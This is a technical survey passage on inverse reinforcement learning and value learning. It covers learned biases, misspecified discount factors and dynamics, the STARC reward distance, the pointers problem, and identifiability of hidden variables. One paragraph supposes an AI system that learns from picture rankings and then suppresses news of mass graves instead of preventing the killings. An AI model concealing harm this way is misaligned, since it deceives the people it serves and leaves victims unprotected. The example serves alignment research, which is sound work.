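No list of biases is likely to be complete. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore train a neural network to act as the decision rule. It takes a world and a reward and produces a policy. They assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar worlds, and add one of two further assumptions:

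- The observer knows the agent's reward on some tasks, as in Reddy and colleagues' work on false beliefs. Here the network learns the whole decision rule from those tasks before the learner infers the other rewards.
- The agent is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and the learner then adjusts the rule and the rewards together to fit the real one.

Known rewards exclude most of the strange pairs. If the observer knows that the courier was paid to go to the shop on Monday and to go home on Tuesday, and she did both, she can't be minimising her reward or ignoring it. The observer still has to assume that the courier plans the same way on other days.

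Assuming that the agent is near-optimal excludes the minimiser but not the habit pair, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. It also doesn't exclude an agent that earns 1 for every choice it happens to make. Shah and colleagues avoid this last case by considering only rewards that are functions of the state, and they rely on the network's starting point to keep it from learning the habit rule.

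They tested both methods on simulated 14-by-14 grids with 12 kinds of agent, including hyperbolic discounters, overconfident agents and noisy versions of each. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the first also had the true rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much of the highest possible reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward. The last column shows how often the learned rule and reward together predicted an optimal agent's actions after the walls moved.

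| Decision rule used by the learner | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained on soft-optimal agents | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
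| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, not a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The learner with no assumption about rationality predicted the optimal agent best but inferred an almost worthless reward, while the exact planner did the reverse. Several actions are often equally good on these grids, which lowers all the accuracy figures, but the pattern is what one would expect from Christiano's argument.

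Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning biases is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. That is true when the exact planner's assumptions fit the agent, but when the agent was optimal apart from noise in its choices, the exact planner earned 8.7 per cent and both learned rules earned about 91 per cent. The experiment also provided far more information about rewards than an observer of real people could expect.

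### When irrationality helps

If the observer does know the agent's biases, those biases can make its goals easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe biases as changes to the planning equation. For example, a short-sighted agent has a smaller discount factor, and an optimistic agent overestimates the probability of good outcomes. Soft optimality also counts as a bias.

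A soft-optimal agent's choices reveal more about its goals than a perfect optimiser's, because they show how strongly it prefers one action to another and not only which is best. Chan and colleagues prove that when the same action is best under every possible reward, a soft-optimal agent's policy can still determine the reward completely, even though a perfect optimiser's policy contains no information about it.

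They then simulated eight kinds of bias in small random worlds. For seven of them, at least one strength of the bias made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. They picked the best strength of each bias after running the simulations, and many other strengths made inference harder, so this shows only that biases can help.

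In a driving simulation, the learner had to tell apart four rewards that put different weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the learner gave the true reward a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed, and the learner then typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50 per cent.

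These gains require the right model of the bias. When the learner in Chan and colleagues' study treated biased agents as soft-optimal, it could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task for a robot, but they haven't tested this with people.

### Looking inside the agent

Two agents with the same policy can run different programs, so an observer who can examine the program has evidence that behaviour doesn't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a very strong hand whose opponent has bet confidently throughout. She calls, which could be because she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing to him and judges from his confidence that he has the better hand.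 The two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is rational under both because her beliefs also differ.

Her program could show what she wants. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from her opponent's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win. But this works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might represent something else, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

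### Attributing goals to anything

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical version of this idea in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They fix the decision rule by assuming that the system always acts optimally, and let its beliefs and goal vary together. An attribution consists of a world that the system supposedly believes in and a success signal in that world. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success occurs at least once.

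They prove that every system has a permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, such as a goal whose success doesn't depend on what the system does. Any deterministic system also has an attribution for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. For the courier who always goes to the shop and stays there, it could be the belief that any other choice would make success permanently impossible. This resembles the reward of 1 for each choice she happens to make, except that the oddity is now in her beliefs.

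In McGregor and colleagues' framework, requiring beliefs to change sensibly as the system learns doesn't exclude any such attributions unless the system has limits such as a poor memory. This is because after any observation, an updated version of a permissible attribution is still permissible. The update is slightly unusual, because the system must also assume that it hasn't yet succeeded. For example, a courier who needs to deliver one parcel, and doesn't know whether she already has, should plan as if she hasn't, because only then do her actions still matter.

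McGregor and colleagues regard the variety of attributions as a strength, since taking Dennett's stance is the observer's choice. That is reasonable for describing a system, but an assistant has to act on one attribution or weigh several. Their framework cannot yet rank attributions as more or less natural. They suspect that such a ranking depends on the limits of a system's memory and computation, which they have only begun to study.

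## How wrong can the specified part be before the inferred goal is wrong?

An observer has to assume something about an agent's decision rule, discount factor and world, and for a real agent none of these assumptions is exactly true. Statisticians usually test a model by how well it predicts new data, but in IRL this tests only the predicted actions, because the reward is a latent variable that never appears in the data.

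Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a model can predict the data well and still get its latent variables wrong. If some setting of the model's parameters matches reality, a learner with enough data will normally find it. A misspecified model has no such setting, so the best-fitting parameters depend on where the data come from. Steinhardt illustrates this by fitting a straight line to a curve. If the curve is $y = x^2$, the best line has a slope of 1 for data spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 5 for data between 2 and 3. More data from the same range won't fix this, because no straight line matches the curve.

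In another of his examples, an economist infers how much shoppers like each drink from what they buy. Shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. Suppose half the days are warm, and shoppers choose a cold drink over a hot one 88 per cent of the time on warm days and 12 per cent on cool ones. Overall they choose each drink half the time, so the economist concludes that shoppers like both equally. This conclusion predicts total sales correctly but will be badly wrong in a heatwave. If the data record something that goes with warm weather, such as whether the shopper wore sunglasses, the economist may instead conclude that people in sunglasses have a special taste for cold drinks.

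Steinhardt expects a mixture of such errors in practice. He calls it a "notational sleight of hand" to assume that a variable measures someone's utility just because the modeller named it "utility". He suggests judging an inferred value by how well it predicts behaviour across many changed situations, though he admits it is unclear how to train a model for situations nobody has observed.

### Actions, information and plans

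Steinhardt and Evans apply this argument to IRL. An observer who thinks an agent could have done something it couldn't will mistake inability for dislike. If a courier always walks because her bicycle is broken, an observer who doesn't know it is broken concludes that she dislikes cycling. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied mistakes about the available choices and found them catastrophic in some cases.

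Deciding what counts as an action can also introduce errors. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, the blow may not reveal anything about his values. A program that labels actions in video footage still has to either count the blow as an action or leave it out, and the learner can't check that decision because it never observes the pilot's thoughts.

An observer who is wrong about what the agent knows can also infer the wrong goal. Someone who walks to a café after closing time probably wanted a drink, but an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. A person who keeps forgetting passwords is even harder to model, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others. An observer who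 leaves forgetting out of the model might infer that the person wants to keep resetting passwords.

Procrastination shows how an observer who assumes the wrong decision rule can miss a strong preference. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last. A rational agent would do it on the first day or never, because finishing early is slightly better. A hyperbolic discounter can put it off even if she cares about it a great deal. Suppose writing the paper gives her a utility of $-1$ that day and $4$ two days later, and she divides any utility $d$ days away by $1+d$. Working today is worth $4/3 - 1 = 0.33$ and working tomorrow is worth $4/4 - 1/2 = 0.5$, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every day until the last, when she works because her only alternative is never doing it.

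In the simulation, one learner assumed that Alice was optimal apart from noise, while another also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After Alice had waited six days, the first learner was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally wrote it, this learner attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it had started. The second learner never became confident that she didn't care about the paper.

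Long plans also make it easier for a wrong reward to fit the data well. If someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something on the hundredth, a model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but a small error in how the work leads to it might get two days wrong and so score worse. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that a real goal shows in the details of how someone works, but they recall that language models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models built on it. The data may also be incomplete, as when a website records a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the internship that followed.

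### What each decision rule tolerates

These examples show that errors can matter, but not which errors are safe. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the standard decision rules. Let $f(R)$ be the policy that the learner expects from an agent with reward $R$, and $g(R)$ the policy that such an agent really follows. Both $f$ and $g$ combine a decision rule with dynamics and a discount factor. The learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$ produced by the true reward $R^*$ and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

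1. Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
2. Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
4. $f$ and $g$ are not the same.

The first condition guarantees that the learner infers a reward equivalent to the true one. The second excludes cases where the error happens to cancel a blind spot in the learner's assumptions. The third ensures that the learner never observes a policy that its assumptions rule out.

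"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. By Theorem 2.6, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

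| Decision rule the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | None | None |
| Ramachandran and Amir's agent | Wrong amount of noise | Any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest |
| Soft-optimal agent | Wrong amount of noise | No simple description |

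The tolerance for a wrong amount of noise is reassuring, since observers rarely know how noisy an agent is. The broader tolerance of Ramachandran and Amir's rule arises because, if the agent chooses the best action most often, an observer can tell from the record which action is best. But the observer can't tell how much better it is. Suppose a courier picks the better action 71 per cent of the time whatever is at stake. The learner will find her best plan, but will infer that she cares as much about a trivial choice as about a vital one. If an assistant can't carry out her best plan, it then has no reliable way to choose the next best.

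A soft-optimal agent's most frequent action isn't always its best one. In the earlier example, a traveller reaches a junction where the left turn leads to one road and the right turn to two. If the left road is better than either of the others by 0.3, a soft-optimal traveller still turns right 60 per cent of the time because more roads lie that way. A learner that assumes Ramachandran and Amir's rule infers that turning right is better by 0.39.

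The first row of the table agrees with the experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which a learner that assumed the agent optimised perfectly failed once the agent's choices were noisy.

Theorem 3.7 extends the analysis to the world model. If redistribution under the dynamics each agent uses changes neither the assumed agent's policies nor the real agent's, the learner is not robust to any error in the dynamics. If potential shaping changes neither agent's policies, the learner is not robust to any error in the discount factor, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes. All three decision rules in the table meet these conditions. However, the theorem requires the learned and true rewards to have exactly the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate supposed that the optimal policies would be similar if the discount factor and dynamics were nearly right.

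### The distance between two rewards

To check this, Skalse and Abate needed to measure how far apart two rewards are. Euclidean distance is misleading because it doesn't reflect how rewards rank policies. Valuing the shop at 1 and valuing it at 1,000 are far apart but rank all policies the same way, while 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate raise this objection to earlier work by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan on wrong models of human behaviour, and also object that it assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have.

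Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead use a measure called the STARC distance:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from $R$ by potential shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by the square root of that sum, unless the sum is zero. Call the result $s(R)$.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary distance between the results:

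$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2)\rVert_2 .$$

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The table shows this distance for the courier example without weather, where the true reward is 1 for each step at the shop.

| Learned reward | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| 5 for each step at the shop | 0 |
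| 1 for each step at the shop and 0.1 for each choice to move | 0.08 |
| 1 for each step at the shop and 1.1 for each choice to move | 0.50 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.50 |
| 1 for each choice to move, nothing else | 0.71 |
| −1 for each step at the shop | 1 |

A distance of 0.5 is a serious error. An assistant that optimised the third reward would send the courier back and forth forever. Starting from the shop, this is worth 5.3 to her, whereas staying there would be worth 10. By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards. They describe it as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, at right angles to each other, but their formula gives 0.71 for a right angle, as in the fifth row.

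The distance also limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of $R_1$ under policy $\pi$. If $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. A similar bound from below shows that a large distance always makes a large loss possible. Any other measure with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

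A learner is $\epsilon$-robust if it meets the four conditions with "equivalent" replaced by "at most $\epsilon$ apart". By Theorem 1, if any two rewards the learner can't tell apart are at distance zero, the errors that an $\epsilon$-robust learner tolerates are those in which the real agent behaves exactly as the assumed kind of agent would if its reward changed by at most $\epsilon$. For example, a restless courier who leaves home 72 per cent of the time and the shop 32 per cent behaves like a soft-optimal courier who gains 0.1 each time she chooses to move. If her restlessness isn't a preference, the learner's error is 0.08.

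### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

Theorem 4 contradicts the earlier guess. It assumes that potential shaping doesn't change the policies a decision rule produces, and that the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes. Under these assumptions, if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the learner is not $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, whichever discount factor one uses to measure the distance.

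Suppose a courier can go straight to a customer or stop at a depot first. We add 900 to her reward for going to the depot and subtract 1,000 from her reward for leaving it on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, because $900 - 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 0$. With a discount factor of 0.91, they make the detour worse by 10, enough to outweigh any ordinary reason for making it. Scaling up both changes can make this difference arbitrarily large.

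The same thing can happen to the courier who moves between home and the shop. Her true discount factor is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.91. Whatever extra value the learner gives to being at the shop rather than at home, some reward fits her policy perfectly. If the extra value is 100, that reward is −82 for setting out for the shop, 90 for setting out from it, 9 for staying there and −1 for staying at home. With the true discount factor, this reward ranks all her policies in exactly the wrong order, so its distance from the true reward is 1. The reversal occurs whenever the learner sets the extra value above 90, far more than the true 1.1.

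Skalse and Abate show in their longer paper that when the assumptions are correct, the ambiguity that remains under the standard decision rules does no harm in the original environment. If the assumptions are wrong, the learned reward can fail even in that environment, because the rewards that fit the agent's behavior can differ from the true reward in harmful ways.

### Dynamics that are slightly wrong

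Theorem 5 makes the same claim about dynamics, for any decision rule whose policies stay the same under redistribution. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with an agent on a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery floor, a step to the right lands the agent to the right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, while on a firm floor it always lands directly to the right.

Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any landing to the right. A second gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing on either right diagonal. Both give the opposite values for landings to the left. On the slippery floor, a step to the right averages 1 under both functions, so the agent behaves identically. On the firm floor, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left. If the agent goes right on the slippery floor, a learner that assumes the floor is firm infers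 a reward function that favours going right on a firm floor, even when the agent has the second function.

This also explains the 0.5 in both theorems. When two opposite rewards produce the same behaviour, the learned reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot be redistributed across next states. Potential shaping is still possible, but it uses the dynamics to average over next states, so wrong dynamics can reverse the inferred reward. For the courier, a reversal requires even more extreme values. If the learner assumes that 91 per cent of moves succeed instead of 90, the ranking reverses only when the learner's value for being at the shop rather than at home is above 900.

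### A policy that is slightly wrong

An observer's estimate of the policy also contains small errors, because every record is finite. By Theorem 2, a learner is $\epsilon$-robust to all policy changes of size up to $\delta$ if and only if rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart always produce policies more than $\delta$ apart. By Theorem 3, this condition fails for every $\epsilon$ below 1 and every $\delta$ above 0 if the decision rule's policies change continuously with the reward and the candidates include every reward of some fixed size.

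For example, a courier who values the shop at 0.01 leaves home 50.2 per cent of the time, and one who values it at −0.01 leaves 49.8 per cent. A tiny error could lead the observer to confuse these opposite rewards. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because adding 100 to every reward makes both large and leaves the choices unchanged.

The theorem covers all possible agents, so it is less worrying once the observer has seen a particular one. A soft-optimal agent that ranks all policies equally picks each action equally often. The courier's choices are far from even, so she can't be one of the nearly indifferent agents in the example. If the observer overestimates how often she leaves home by one percentage point and underestimates how often she stays at the shop by the same amount, the inferred reward changes by only about 0.04.

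### Dynamics estimated from data

The guarantee by Rolland and colleagues for estimated dynamics, their Theorem 8, requires an observer to know the courier's success rates of 90 and 60 per cent to within about 0.7 percentage points. Their Theorem 9 shows how much data is enough. With $n$ states, $k$ actions and $N$ samples, the error in every estimated table $\hat P_a$ satisfies, with probability above $1-\delta$,

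$$\lVert P_a - \hat P_a \rVert_2 \le n\sqrt{\frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2N}} + \frac{2(n+1)\log(nk/\delta)}{3N}.$$

For the courier, this means about 44,000 samples in each environment at 95 per cent confidence. If the road is closed in the second environment, about 3,600 are enough. The bound is cautious, as an ordinary calculation at two standard errors gives about 7,000 attempted moves for the 90 per cent success rate and 19,000 for the 60 per cent rate.

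Passing this test means the true dynamics would identify the reward. It doesn't limit the error in a reward calculated from the estimated dynamics, though that error can be small even when the test fails. If the observer thinks the second success rate is 61 per cent instead of 60, the observer infers that the shop is worth 1.15 more than home instead of 1.10 more.

### The worst case and the likely case

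Under Skalse and Abate's worst-case definitions, a learner fails if there is even one bad pair of rewards. The pairs that make the courier's learner fail involve large rewards that almost cancel. Whether a learner would select such rewards depends on which candidates it searches and how it ranks them.

Suppose the observer knows that the courier cares only about being at the shop and has to infer how much. The true value is 1. The table shows how quite large mistakes in the other assumptions affect the estimate.

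| Mistaken assumption | Inferred reward at the shop |
|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 1.88 |
| Moves succeed 60 per cent of the time instead of 90 | 1.05 |

In each case, the inferred reward is a positive multiple of the true one, so the STARC distance is zero. Now suppose the observer also has to infer whether she likes moving for its own sake, and wrongly believes that moves from home succeed only 60 per cent of the time. The observer then infers that each move is worth 0.18 and each step at the shop 1.02. The distance is 0.13, which is noticeable but much smaller than it would be if the inferred reward were the reverse of the true one.

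Skalse and Abate (2023) accept that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of their negative results. They give the example of rewards that are zero except on a single transition. A wrong discount factor may then do no harm, but only because the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. In their probabilistic version, the learned reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards with probability $1-\delta$, the learner always chooses from that set when it can, and its assumptions are $\epsilon$-robust within the set.

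Experiments suggest that errors grow more gradually in practice than the theorems imply. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found that errors caused by a wrong model of the agent's biases shrank as the model improved.

Restricting the candidate rewards helps only if the true reward is among them. Suppose the courier doesn't care where she is but gains 1 from each choice to move, so she moves 73 per cent of the time from either place. An observer who assumes that she cares only about the shop, and who records only her decisions at home, infers that the shop is worth 1.12 and correctly predicts how often she moves from there. Recording her decisions at the shop too would reveal the mistake, because no single value for being at the shop could explain why she usually goes there from home and usually leaves once she is there.

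Skalse and Abate conclude that developers should use IRL cautiously, examine the rewards it produces and combine it with other sources of data. They call for algorithms designed to tolerate wrong assumptions, and cite *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), which proposes one for cases where the assumed dynamics are wrong. They also mention planning with a learned reward while allowing for the possibility that it is wrong, for instance by penalising side effects that the reward doesn't cover.

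## Does prior structure make the learned model match the true one?

The courier and the observer can both see her location and the weather, so they can easily agree on what those variables are. But people mostly care about things they have to infer. A courier who wants her customers to be happy sees only smiles, tips and complaints, so their happiness is a latent variable in her model. To learn this goal, the observer needs a variable that matches hers. Prior knowledge about features, graphs and dynamics only helps if it refers to the same variables as the agent's goal.

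### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He represents a person as an ideal Bayesian agent whose world model is a causal graph over variables $X$. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid do(A=a)\,],$$

where "do" means that the agent sets the action itself and uses its model to work out the consequences. It never observes most of the variables directly. Its eyes receive light, and from that it infers trees, cars and other people.

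The agent's choices depend on its estimate of $u$, but it cares about the true value. It wants people to be happy, not just to look happy. It only needs to know how $u$ changes with the variables its actions affect, so it never has to calculate $u$ in full. It can therefore value the happiness of a stranger it will never think about. This preference does not show in its behaviour, just as a preference about an exogenous variable does not.

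Suppose an AI system tries to learn someone's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. A genocide is taking place in some of these worlds. She ranks a world low if she sees mass graves in a picture, but she can't object to killings that the pictures don't show. The system may conclude that she dislikes news reports of mass graves, and it will then suppress the reports if that is easier than preventing the killings. Asking her to rank the system's actions instead doesn't solve this, because she can't foresee all their consequences. Some actions may not fit into her model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't fit into a premodern thinker's.

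In the earlier example of a customer who rates a delivery robot, a learner could correct a similar error by modelling the customer's beliefs, because both their models had a variable for whether the parcel was damaged. Wentworth gives the harder example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but nothing in an accurate model of the world corresponds to a ghost.

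An AI system that uses the person's model will make the same wrong predictions she does, but if it uses a better model, the variables her values depend on may not exist in it. Steinhardt warned that a variable labelled "utility" in the learner's model may measure something else. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse, because the inputs to the utility function come from the person's model, which the system's designers can't choose.

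Some statisticians have doubted that latent variables refer to anything. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who argued in 1984 that "verbal ability" is only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests, though he accepted that such variables can be useful. If happiness is also just shorthand, a learner that uses a different shorthand may have the wrong goal without being mistaken about the world.

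### Finding hidden variables

Many latent variables refer to something real, and researchers have studied when a learner can recover them from data. Suppose a sensor in a parcel gives two readings that depend in an unknown way on how much heat and shock the parcel has been exposed to. Heat and shock are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. The courier cares only about shock.

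A learner could explain the readings with heat and shock. It could explain them equally well with

$$u = \frac{\text{heat} + \text{shock}}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{\text{heat} - \text{shock}}{\sqrt 2},$$

which are also independent and follow the same bell curve. No number of readings would favour one pair over the other.

Correct prior knowledge can become false when the learner applies it to the wrong pair of variables. The courier cares about only one of heat and shock, but if the learner assumes she cares about only one of $u$ and $v$, it rules out her real goal. The wrong pair can also make the dependency graph misleading. If careful driving reduces shock but nothing she does affects heat, then heat is exogenous and the learner can't tell from her behaviour whether she minds it. But her driving affects both $u$ and $v$, so a learner that uses them finds no exogenous variable and has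 no sign that part of her reward is hidden.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this ambiguity extends beyond the bell curve to any two or more independent hidden variables. There are infinitely many reversible ways to mix such variables so that each new variable depends on all the old ones and the joint distribution stays the same. This holds, for example, for variables spread evenly over an interval. A method that uses only the readings therefore can't be sure of finding the true variables.

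A learner may still succeed in practice if its built-in assumptions suit the data. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods for separating hidden variables, training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known true variables. The random starting point and the settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method did. Some models did well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without knowing the true variables.

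Telling the learner some of the variables in advance does not always let it recover the others. If the sensor responds only to heat and shock, and the learner knows heat and knows that shock is independent of it, then readings that change smoothly determine shock up to a change of scale. If the sensor also responds to damp, a learner that knows heat can still mix shock with damp, and can mix them differently at each temperature. The variable it learns in place of shock may then depend on heat, shock and damp, even though it was told heat correctly.

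### Extra observations

Additional information about each parcel can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the record shows which van carried each parcel, and one van has worn springs, so the standard deviation of shock is twice that of heat among its parcels. Among those parcels, $u$ and $v$ have a correlation of −0.6, while heat and shock are still independent, so the learner can reject $u$ and $v$. But if the vans differ only in their average heat and shock, $u$ and $v$ remain independent within each van, and knowing the van doesn't help.

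Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove a general version that allows any reversible relationship between hidden variables and readings, even with some added noise. The hidden variables must be independent given the extra observation (here, the van), and each must follow a distribution with $k$ adjustable parameters from a broad class called the exponential family. With $n$ hidden variables, the extra observation must take at least $nk+1$ values that affect the parameters in sufficiently different ways. If the averages and spreads of heat and shock both vary, the learner needs data from at least five vans.

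Under these conditions, the learner recovers certain functions of the hidden variables, but they may be linearly mixed. Further mild conditions usually rule out the mixing. The learner then knows each variable except for its order in the list and its scale, which may be unevenly stretched or reversed. The result doesn't show which variable is "shock". An uneven scale also matters if the learner assumes the reward is a weighted sum of the variables. If the courier loses 1 for each unit of shock, her reward is a straight line on the true scale but a curve on an unevenly stretched one.

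In simulations with five hidden variables and 40 segments of data, the recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three other methods failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that the theorem also covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that such results assume unlimited data, so a researcher can't use them to determine how many parcels to record.

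### A known graph

In *Causal Component Analysis*, Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023) ask what a learner can recover if it knows the dependency graph of the hidden variables but not their values or how the readings depend on them. The learner has data from interventions. Each intervention changes how one variable arises, and the learner knows which one. A perfect intervention also cuts the variable off from its causes. For example, if rough roads cause shock and shock causes breakage, shaking parcels at random, whatever the road, would be a perfect intervention on shock.

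The learner can recover every variable up to its own scale from ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable, if each intervention changes its variable's distribution enough. With imperfect interventions, a variable may remain mixed with its direct and indirect causes, so the learned "breakage" might partly measure the roughness of the road. Even if the learner knows the graph, it can't recover all the variables when the experimenter intervenes on every variable but one and that one has a cause in the graph.

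A learner that doesn't know the graph may need more interventions. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and Shanmugam, 2024) shows that one intervention per hidden variable is enough if the readings are linear mixtures of those variables, but uses two for more general mixtures. These interventions are "hard", meaning that they cut a variable off from its causes. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) proves that the two interventions can be "uncoupled", so the learner doesn't have to know which ones changed the same variable.

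| Known in advance | Interventions | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and targets (Liang and colleagues) | One perfect intervention per variable | Each variable, up to scale |
| Graph and targets (Liang and colleagues) | One imperfect intervention per variable | Each variable, possibly mixed with its causes |
| Targets, and that the graph has no arrows (Liang and colleagues) | One on every variable except one | Each variable, up to scale |
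| Linear mixing (Varici and colleagues) | One hard intervention per variable | The variables and the graph, up to order and scale |
| Smooth, reversible mixing (Varici and colleagues) | Two hard interventions per variable | The variables and the graph, up to order and scale |

With general mixtures, a learner that knows the graph and the targets therefore needs only one intervention per variable instead of two. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) studies learners that know neither. Some ambiguities then remain that no such data can resolve, but the strength of the hidden variables' effects on one another is the same in all the remaining solutions.

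In simulations by Liang and colleagues, a learner that wrongly assumed the graph had no arrows recovered the variables less accurately than one with the right graph, and the gap grew as the true variables became more dependent on one another.

These experiments compare the learned variables with the true ones, which is a stricter test than predicting the readings. But the theorems assume that the hidden variables generate the data and that someone can change them. An experimenter can shake a parcel, but changing a customer's happiness without changing anything else is much harder, and changing a variable that doesn't exist, such as a ghost's happiness, is impossible. Even if the learner recovered every variable in the world, the courier might use different ones in her own model of it.

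### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a latent variable in one agent's model must have a counterpart in another's. Suppose a refrigerated van carries two crates of milk, and the milk goes sour exactly when the fridge fails. Whether the fridge failed is then a natural latent, because it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know whether the fridge failed, looking at one crate tells us nothing more about the other.
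- **Redundancy:** either crate alone is enough to tell us whether the fridge failed.

Their Theorem 2 concerns two agents who make the same predictions about two observations, such as the states of the two crates. Each agent has a latent variable that fully accounts for the connection between the observations. The first agent can then be certain that her latent variable is a function of the other agent's, whichever one the other agent uses, if and only if hers is natural.

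The "if" part holds because any variable that accounts for the connection between the crates must contain all the information they share. Both crates show whether the fridge failed, so the variable must contain that fact. A program might track the van's battery instead of its fridge, but if the battery variable accounts for the connection, it must also determine whether the fridge failed.

For the "only if" part, suppose the second agent uses the full state of the first crate as its latent variable. This satisfies mediation, since someone who knows everything about the first crate learns nothing more about it by looking at the second. The first agent's variable must then be a function of the first crate alone. The same argument applies to the second crate, so the first agent's variable must satisfy redundancy.

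Wentworth and Lorell argue that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. The theorem is also a partial reply to Everitt, because every model that meets the conditions must contain the natural latent in some form, which makes it more than one modeller's shorthand.

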